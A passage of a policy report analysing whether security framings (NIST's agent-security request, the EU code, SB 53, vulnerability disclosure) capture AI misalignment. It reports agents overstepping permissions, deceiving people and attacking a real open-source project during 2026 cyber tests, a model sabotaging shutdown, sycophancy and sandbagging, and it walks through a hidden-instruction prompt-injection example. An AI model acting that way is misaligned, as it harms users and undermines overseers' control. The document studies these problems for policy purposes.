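- An uncompromised model may behave in a way that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect. NIST's examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose.

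The centre could include uncompromised models because the three properties describe what happens to information, regardless of who causes it. If a company's payroll file is wiped, the staff can't use it, whether the culprit was a hacker, a careless clerk or an AI agent trying to free up disk space. NIST only had to drop the assumption that there is an attacker, and could leave what security protects unchanged. NIST's announcement of the request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, explicitly includes harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

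MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, described the request as part of a Trump administration push to move NIST from evaluating existential risk to developing security practices. If so, the request still covers one of the main worries about existential risk, a model with aims of its own.

The scope of the request also fits poorly with the view of critics who expect a security body to put misuse first. Comments on misaligned agents were in scope, but NIST said it did not want comments on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks.

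NIST invited comments on misalignment but gave the subject little prominence. Misaligned objectives appear in one clause of the background section, and none of the questions that follow mentions them. When NIST asked about controls on the model itself, its only example was making models more robust against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A respondent who went straight to the questions could easily have missed that NIST wanted comments on misalignment.

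### What the three properties leave out

An AI agent can be misaligned even when nobody has compromised it and its user is honest, and only some of its misaligned conduct threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

| What the agent does | Threat to one of the three properties |
|---|---|
| Deletes a database to free up space | Yes, to availability |
| Copies customer records to an outside server to finish a job faster | Yes, to confidentiality |
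| Overwrites patients' lab results to meet a recruitment quota | Probably, to integrity, though it had permission to edit them |
| Works out colleagues' salaries from documents it may read | Doubtful |
| Invents a rival bid to get a lower price from a supplier | Only if integrity is stretched to cover lying |
| Does badly on purpose in a test of its abilities | Only if integrity is stretched to cover lying |

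The test works best when a misaligned agent does what a hacker might do, and works badly when the agent cheats people without damaging any data, as the simulated vending machine business did when it ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It is also of little use for an agent with a bad disposition that has not yet had a chance to act on it. NIST limited the request to agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes a chatbot that flatters or manipulates its user.

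The salary example comes from the AI company Anthropic (2026), whose reply to the request contains the fullest criticism of the test. An agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters found in shared storage. This does not technically breach confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read every document it used. In another example, an agent without access to email discovers that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

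Anthropic also describes a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent instead deletes every email that fits either. If the user received 400 emails last month and has 300 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the agent deletes 680 emails instead of 20. This is more a misunderstanding than a misaligned aim, but the user still loses 660 emails they meant to keep, even though nobody attacked the agent.

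The lost emails pass the three-property test because the user can no longer read them, but Anthropic points to a second obstacle. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes from federal law, centres on events that threaten the three properties "without lawful authority". The user gave the agent access to the mailbox, so the agent arguably had authority to delete the emails.

Anthropic's account slightly understates what the law covers. The federal definition of an incident also includes violations of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies. If a company's policy barred agents from bypassing access restrictions, the calendar trick would violate it and could count as an incident. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and agents are useful largely because they find methods their users haven't thought of.

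Anthropic found the same gap across NIST's other guidance. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning doesn't cover failures caused by design flaws, and its guide to misuse excludes accidental harm in a footnote. Its incident response guide gives seven examples, all beginning with "an attacker". Anthropic thinks each choice was reasonable by itself, but together they leave out an agent that has valid credentials, stays within its permissions and pursues the wrong goal.

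One of these gaps is useful evidence about crowding out. NIST's April 2024 draft guide to the risks of generative AI named misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but the final version in July dropped that language. Joe Biden was still president, and the US AI Safety Institute wasn't renamed until 2025, so the renaming can't have caused the change. The January 2026 request put misalignment back into a NIST document, this time as a security risk.

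Anthropic wants NIST to develop a shared vocabulary for these failures so that developers can compare and measure them. This would cost the company less than binding rules, which it warns could slow the adoption of AI. But whatever its motives, anyone can check its point about the definitions against the documents it cites. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Microsoft also told NIST that the existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

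### What respondents wrote about

Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, summarised the replies in June 2026, drawing ten lessons from over 80 substantive comments. Respondents agreed that the biggest threat was prompt injection through material an agent reads, and many wanted agents to have verifiable identities, narrow permissions and constant monitoring. Models that no attacker has compromised come up mainly in the last lesson, in the complaint about incident definitions and a proposal for measuring reliability.

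The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. That would cover misalignment only if the extensions filled the gaps that Anthropic described, which an extra chapter on prompt injection would not do.

In May, the centre's staff published their own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They report wide agreement that agents pose new security threats, that these threats discourage people from using agents, and that cybersecurity practices need adapting. This is consistent with what Wallsten and Oh Lam found. The abstract refers to security threats in general and does not separate attacks on models from misbehaviour by uncompromised models.

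Some respondents came close to discussing misalignment but then attributed the problem to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body representing leading AI developers, listed "rogue action" first among its four concerns and defined it broadly enough to include an agent that misbehaves by itself. But it called prompt injection a "core driver" of the risk, recommended research on resisting prompt injection, and never mentioned misalignment. A developer who followed this advice might look for the person who had manipulated a rogue agent, and not know what to do if there wasn't one. The forum's filing left out uncompromised agents even though Anthropic, a founding member, had thought carefully about them.

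Others wrote about their own specialty. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, argued that answering NIST's questions properly requires considering how agents prove who they are. A company needs to know which agent it is dealing with, but an agent that has proved its identity can still falsify a report.

Researchers at Princeton University expected most respondents to concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and the summary by Wallsten and Oh Lam suggests they were right. In Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), they wrote about uncompromised models instead. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that an agent often does different things when it gets the same task twice. For example, an airline's agent might approve a refund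 in three of five identical cases and refuse it in the other two. The researchers call this a security problem because the agent isn't enforcing the airline's policy consistently.

They also found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. Larger models could be less consistent because they have more ways to approach a task. The researchers recommended running each test several times, rewording the instructions, and checking whether an agent can predict its own failures. They took these ideas partly from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers worry about internal failures as much as attacks.

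But the Princeton researchers stressed that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", and moved the discussion from misaligned aims to unreliability. A model that falsified records in five runs out of five would be perfectly consistent, but their tests would probably still catch it because they also measure whether an agent breaks rules and how much harm it does. The tests would be less useful against a model that recognised it was being tested and behaved well until the test ended.

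In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Mallah (2026) described a misaligned agent as a "synthetic insider threat". Like an employee who plans to defraud a company, the agent already has access. It could collect data, passwords and influence in small steps, each allowed by its permissions. An agent clever enough to understand how a company works could also understand how the company monitors it.

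Mallah asked NIST to have evaluators secretly watch agents for long periods in realistic conditions. He wanted them to look for agents that gather more access than their tasks need, shape the information their overseers see, or try to leave something behind that would survive a shutdown. He wanted evaluators of the most advanced systems to compare an agent's behaviour with and without monitoring, and considered any result invalid if evaluators ignored the possibility that the agent knew it was being tested. He also cited research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and wanted guidelines to treat such behaviour as a starting point.

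This is close to what alignment researchers would ask for, in terms that security departments already use. Companies have long investigated staff who abuse legitimate access, so they could start investigating AI agents without first accepting a theory of AI motives. But the insider comparison fits a scheming agent much better than a confused one, and neither Anthropic's email agent nor Princeton's refund agent is scheming.

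The replies are poor evidence of what experts generally think, because the respondents chose themselves. NIST particularly invited agent developers, companies that use agents, and computer security researchers. Many of the firms that replied sell identity checks, monitoring or other security products, and would benefit if NIST recommended such products. Alignment researchers may not have known about the request, or may have assumed that a notice about security wasn't meant for them. The second would mean that the security framing did discourage them, but the number of replies can't show how many people stayed away.

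The summaries are also selective. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't include Mallah's reply in their list of filings, although it covered deceptive models at more length than any other reply described here.

The replies still matter because NIST plans to use them when it writes guidance. The guidance will be voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and that insurers and government buyers may require companies to follow it. If the standard covered only attackers, a company could follow it, ignore signs of misalignment, and still claim to have taken reasonable care.

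### The June 2026 order and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies the leading role in testing advanced models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA will decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

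Whether the order covers a model depends entirely on the model's capability. A model that is good at hacking could be covered however well it behaves, but the order would not cover a deceptive model that is bad at hacking. Once the government has access to a covered model, it could also test the model's disposition, but the order doesn't call for this. The section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This plainly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but it is less clear whom a prosecutor would charge if nobody had told the agent to break in.

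The order doesn't mention the centre. It mentions the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, only as the person through whom the other agencies are to consult the Secretary of Commerce. It also doesn't tell anyone to stop publishing. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported a week after the order that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

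Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June about what he called "reports" of the instruction. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible, and praised its public evaluations of DeepSeek's models, in which it had warned American companies about security weaknesses in Chinese AI. His letter shows that the reports worried him, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

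Later reporting made it more likely that the halt was real. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and said that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of starting, and the next had resigned after a few months.

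The halt was only partial. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 28 October Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with the centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. Its 600 questions measure how much a model helps people with chemistry that could be used for both weapons and ordinary products. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration now prefers to AI.

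The centre still publishes methods, but it seems to have stopped publishing its findings about particular models. Both recent publications deal with how much AI helps people, which researchers study mostly because of misuse. Two publications are too few to establish a pattern, and the centre had shown some interest in models' own conduct before the halt, since Mallah cites a post on its research blog about agents that cheat in evaluations. But if the centre tested an American model for deception today, the public might never find out.

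Secrecy is a drawback of the security framing, largely separate from any preference for one danger over another. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy also hinders work on misalignment, because alignment researchers need to know which models misbehaved, and in what circumstances, before they can study why.

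The most direct reference to misalignment in recent federal policy is in a set of voluntary commitments with no legal force. The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed them at the White House in late September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The administration hasn't said how it will check that they keep these promises.

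Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches and hacks among the force's subjects. Misaligned models could come up under standards, or under breaches if an agent caused one. As with the centre's 2025 mandate, much depends on whether the people doing the work want to include them.

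### The EU code and California's SB 53

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves much less to the staff's discretion. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter, "Safety and Security", applies to the most advanced models and requires developers who sign the code to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

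The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names misalignment with human intentions or values as one possible cause, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. A developer can't exclude misalignment just because nobody has attacked its model. The code also lists model propensities to consider when looking for risks, so it covers a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

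Some misalignment still counts as a security problem under the code. Its rules on reporting serious incidents group cases where a model copies out its own weights with cybersecurity breaches. As in the American request for information, it makes no difference whether a thief or the model took the weights.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

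The law's rules on incident reports describe a clear case of misalignment, though the law doesn't use the word. Developers must tell the state if loss of control of a model causes death or injury. Even when nobody has been hurt, they must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, because otherwise companies would have a reason to avoid such tests.

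Each approach leaves out something that another would cover. If a company's most advanced model secretly disabled its monitor and lied about it, the EU code would treat this as a sign of possible loss of control, and SB 53 might require a report. The American centre could treat the disabled monitor as a loss of integrity or availability, but its definition doesn't specifically address the lie. The EU code and SB 53 would probably not cover the agent that changed patients' lab results to meet its quota, because recruiting the wrong patients for one clinical trial is unlikely to kill fifty people, and people can still shut the agent down. The American request for information, which is written in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, would probably cover it.

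## Can vulnerability procedures handle a model's dispositions?

One of the main attractions of the security framing is that cybersecurity already has a system for reporting failures. But security specialists built that system for vulnerabilities, and it only partly handles a model's dispositions. It works fairly well when a company can identify the version that misbehaved and withdraw it, but badly when nobody attacked the model, the misbehaviour comes and goes, or the fix is to retrain the model. Researchers have proposed a broader system for reporting "flaws", which has some support from AI companies but hardly any track record.

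### The standard procedure

The American nonprofit MITRE manages the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the programme's definition of a vulnerability as a problem in software, hardware or a service that results from an exploitable weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

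The usual procedure has six steps, though the order can vary:

1. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to the company that makes the product.
2. The company reproduces it to check that it is real.
3. An authorised organisation gives it a CVE number, and MITRE settles any dispute.
4. Specialists score its severity with a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.
5. The company fixes it.
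6. The finder or the company publishes the details.

The wait before publication gives the company time to act before criminals learn of the problem. When Google researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, for example, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Governments now require parts of this procedure. Civilian agencies in the United States must have a policy for receiving reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires something similar of software manufacturers.

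### A hidden instruction in a web page

Suppose you ask an AI agent with access to your email to compare hotel prices. One hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward your last ten emails to a stranger, and the agent follows it.

A researcher who discovers this can report it by sending the company the page and a record of what the agent did. The company's engineers might then load the page 20 times. If the agent forwards the emails in 13 runs, the attack works 65% of the time. OpenAI pays for reports of this kind if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026), so this attack would meet that threshold.

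The attack could also get a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues note that LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has received CVE numbers for vulnerabilities to hidden instructions. The attack's severity is fairly easy to judge, because the attacker needs only a web page to get private emails. The company can fix the problem by making the agent ask you before it sends anything, and then publish an account of the attack so that other developers can check their own agents.

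But the model is unchanged. It still tends to obey instructions it finds in web pages, and another page might contain one it can follow without your permission. The first problem caused by a machine learning model to receive a CVE number had a similar remedy. Outsiders could copy a model in Proofpoint's email security system by studying the scores it gave, so the solution was to reveal less information. A company can complete the whole procedure without changing the model's disposition, as critics who make the argument from remedies would expect.

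### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported complaints that it had supported delusions. This was a mild case of misalignment, because OpenAI hadn't intended the behaviour and its published rules for its models discourage it.

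A user could easily have **reported** the problem by sending OpenAI a conversation. Naming the version would have been harder, because OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance and its release notes gave few details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave other details to an open text box, but developers also need to know the version and how the person was using the model.

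**Reproducing** the flattery would have taken more work, since the model didn't flatter people in every answer, and the older version presumably flattered them sometimes too. If engineers gave both versions the same 200 bad business plans, and the old version praised 30 while the new one praised 90, that would be good evidence that the update had made the flattery worse. But the engineers would first have to agree on what counts as flattery. And once OpenAI had withdrawn the update, outsiders could no longer run the comparison.

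GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have qualified for a CVE identifier. Nobody had exploited a weakness, no private data had leaked and the servers kept running. It is also unclear which component the entry would have named. OpenAI had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for answers users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Engineers can often find a fault in ordinary software by removing one change at a time and rerunning the program, but here they might have had to retrain the model for each attempt.

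The severity of ChatGPT's sycophancy depended on who was asking. "Trust your instincts" is harmless advice for someone choosing curtains but dangerous for someone who has decided to stop taking medication. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the same tendency could do more harm without any change in the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy was a response to a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Software companies also argue about severity scores, but a score based on damage to data and servers wouldn't measure this kind of harm.

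OpenAI had a temporary fix within days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This stopped the new behaviour but also removed any improvements in the update. To get them back, OpenAI would have to train a new version, and the flattery could return too. Cattell and colleagues warn that fixing one version of a model doesn't guarantee that later versions will be free of the problem. They want companies to keep the evidence from each report and periodically rerun the same tests.

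*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a short explanation that OpenAI published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account followed three days later. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had found the first statement thin but compared the second to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a system fails. The usual waiting period before disclosure would have been a mistake here, because users needed to know that they might be getting bad advice and there were no criminals to keep the secret from.

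So OpenAI could identify the faulty version, withdraw it and explain what had happened without classifying the case as a vulnerability. These steps are useful, and security teams are practised at them, but so are engineers who keep websites running.

### Which tests could stop a launch

According to OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could have blocked GPT-4o's release "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems.

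Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. But the formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

This is close to what critics of the security framing fear, since evidence of misuse could stop a launch more easily than evidence of a bad disposition. But nothing in the account suggests that tests of dispositions had become less able to stop a launch, or that government talk about security had influenced OpenAI. The company said its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and formal than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. Misuse is probably also easier to test for than a bad disposition.

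OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even without precise measurements. If it kept that promise, the GPT-4o case gave more authority to the people who test dispositions.

### What reward programmes accept

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find vulnerabilities. Google started one for its AI products in October 2025. It excludes alignment issues, along with jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

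The exclusion of prompt injections seems to be narrower than these reports suggest. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts reports of three, and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Google also pays for reports of attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. The researcher who discovered the hotel page would therefore have a good chance of a reward.

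Google's reward programme seems to exclude alignment issues. Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for "content-related issues" and asks people to report them through the products themselves. That is reasonable for flattery, because thousands of people could notice the same habit and all claim a reward. It makes less sense for agents, which do more than produce content. Google offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products. If an agent made the same changes without an attacker, the person who reported it would apparently receive no reward.

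OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, is broader. It accepts safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, including harmful actions by an agent, if the harm is plausible and material. Staff can transfer reports between it and the company's separate security programme. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private competitions for some. The company considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". GPT-4o's flattery might not qualify, unless returning to an older version counts as a discrete step.

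Anthropic's bug bounty for its infrastructure and code excludes problems with model outputs, which the company asks people to email to a separate address. By May 2026 it had also closed an older disclosure programme and told people to use this bounty instead, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for problems with models, but it is aimed at universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions.

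The programmes would probably treat three kinds of report as follows:

| Programme | A web page hijacks an agent | An agent deletes files unprompted | A chatbot flatters its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI rewards | Accepted if it leads to a listed harm, such as a data leak | Apparently excluded | Excluded |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Accepted if the harm is plausible and material | Case by case, with doubtful prospects |
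| Anthropic's bug bounty | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded, but Anthropic takes reports by email |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Outside its stated aim | Outside its stated aim | Outside its stated aim |

These rules affect what outsiders look for, because someone who hunts for bugs to earn money has little reason to spend a month studying whether a model lies to honest users. The rules are poor evidence of how much companies care about misalignment, since a company can also have its own staff study dispositions or pay researchers to do so. OpenAI's programme also shows that a company can extend a security reporting method to misalignment.

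What happens to a report after it is submitted may matter as much as the reward. Before OpenAI opened its safety bounty, Longpre and colleagues examined four reporting forms run by AI developers. Three accepted only vulnerabilities. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, accepted safety incidents, but it was the only one with no arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations or making them public. A complaint about flattery could have reached OpenAI through this form, but other companies whose models had the same problem wouldn't have heard about it.

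### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Cattell and colleagues want to replace the idea of a vulnerability with the broader idea of a flaw, which they define as unexpected behaviour by a model that falls outside the intent and scope of its design. A flaw doesn't have to involve an attacker or any harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A company would state publicly what its model is for and which faults it doesn't plan to fix soon. Anyone could then submit examples of the model behaving differently.

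The company would check the examples and decide whether they contradicted its statement. If it rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential company data. The panel would also check that the finder hadn't chosen unrepresentative examples. A spam filter that misses one email isn't flawed, because everyone expects a few mistakes, but a simple method that gets any email past the filter would be worth reporting.

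GPT-4o fits this definition much better than the CVE definition. OpenAI had said that it didn't want sycophancy, so the comparison of 200 business plans would be a good report even without an attacker. But each company writes its own standard, so a company that promised very little would have very few flaws. Cattell and colleagues found that the AI company Mistral had described one model so sparsely that their process would hardly work for it.

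Their partial answer is to extend the statement whenever enough people start using a model for something new. OpenAI said that deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus when it released the update. Under this rule, bad personal advice could count as a flaw once that use became common, whatever OpenAI had planned.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in a way that depends less on the company, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They credit this definition partly to Cattell and colleagues and partly to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. Because the policy can be implicit, a company can't avoid reports by leaving a rule unwritten, but people also have more to argue about.

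### A trial with 495 hackers

In August 2024, organisers of an event at the DEF CON hacking conference tested the proposal on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They deliberately published overstated claims about OLMo and paid people who could prove a claim false. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 in total.

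The rules didn't require an attack, so a participant could have shown that OLMo gave harmless but wrong answers to ordinary questions it was supposed to handle. Yet most reports were about getting past the model's safeguards to produce harmful text. Broadening the definition evidently wasn't enough to change what participants looked for, though a hacking conference is where you would most expect people to look for attacks.

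Many reports contained a single successful trick, but the reviewers wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. They began offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. One security engineer started by submitting single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the reviewers rejected them. After several conversations with them, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350. His case offers some reassurance to critics who worry about the habits of security staff.

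Teaching people to do this took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues describe each submission as a scientific argument that needed its own small peer review, and they doubt that the event would have succeeded without in-person help. A company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't give everyone that much attention. McGregor and colleagues suggest using reputation scores to filter the people who submit reports, but these scores might also filter out a newcomer who had noticed something important.

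The reviewers also found that OLMo wasn't the only cause of some failures. A separate model was supposed to block harmful requests, but when it detected one, it only prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, and OLMo didn't always refuse. As with GPT-4o, the fault lay partly in how the components worked together.

### Adoption and objections

FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, is the most developed version of the idea so far. Early in the form, the person reporting a flaw states whether it has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. If malicious use isn't plausible, the form skips the questions about attackers, but the report still counts. The person has to fill in only six fields and can then send the same report to several companies, security bodies and public databases.

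OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and the security centre CERT all helped develop the reporting system. Longpre and colleagues say that several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting with it, but leave whether it will increase reporting to future research. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system, in which Meta could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models. The paper also recommends legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith.

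Longpre and colleagues raise several objections to their own system, FLARE-AI. A central collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, so the system doesn't store reports by default. Large companies may find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. It also doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a developer with a legal duty to report an incident would have to do that separately.

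A harder problem is deciding which behaviour is unacceptable. People can usually agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to read your email, but they will disagree about whether a model is politically biased. Someone who reports bias may also have picked examples to suit a cause. An independent panel could help, but it would be making judgments that security specialists have rarely had to make.

Even with better forms, engineers may be unable to reproduce misaligned behaviour. The hotel's web page contains the same hidden instruction every time they load it, but a model that can tell a test from real work might behave well whenever they test it. If it deletes records only when it believes nobody is watching, an honest report about it could fail at the second step of the procedure. At DEF CON, the organisers automatically logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could dispute what the model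 had done. Similar logs from real use would prove that the model had deleted the records, but the company might still be unable to find out how often it does so.

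## Did investigations of the July 2026 incidents examine the models' own conduct?

Investigators studied the models' conduct after both main incidents of July 2026, but at different speeds. The UK institute, AISI, published a security report a week after discovering its incident and followed it eleven weeks later with a study of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had outside researchers looking at its agents' behaviour within eight days of announcing that the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The researchers' findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

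Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the developers' usual safeguards turned off. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

### The institute's security report

AISI measures hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In late July it was comparing a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times in all, with access to the open internet and without the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

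Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts may overstate the difference between the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to several more.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

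On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

AISI blamed the incident partly on the agents' persistence, but mostly on the test. The task was very hard, and a mistake in some of the prompts made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The agents had open internet access, and their instructions didn't tell them to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told.

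AISI's remedies also concerned testing. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations in real time, and design them on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. It also searched old records for similar behaviour, and had covered about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. None of this would change Mythos 5's disposition, but AISI could not do that itself, because only Anthropic could retrain the model.

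The report did discuss the model's conduct, describing the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. It said the faulty prompts couldn't fully explain the deception, because agents sometimes did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It also promised an analysis from an alignment perspective. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) classed the incident as "genie behavior", his term for this kind of unsanctioned action.

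In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Its technical report, which Willison quoted, called this "uncertain". If the agent mistook a real programmer for a character in the exercise, clearer instructions and a closed network would probably solve most of the problem. If it had good evidence that the programmer was real and attacked anyway, it might also do harm in jobs unrelated to hacking.

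### Replaying the attack

Six of the institute's researchers tried to settle this by replaying the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task can't keep the whole record in view, so it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was fictional. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet.

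In some runs of each version, they let the model continue its task while another AI with no internet connection made up realistic responses to the model's actions. In others, they stopped the model and asked it questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But it still attacked, or prepared to attack, in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

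Both sides of the argument about security framing could use these results. A plain prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, whereas 16 facts had stopped it in none, so the instructions that AISI left out in July might have prevented much of the trouble. But a company would want a model that stops once it recognises the harm, without having to be told.

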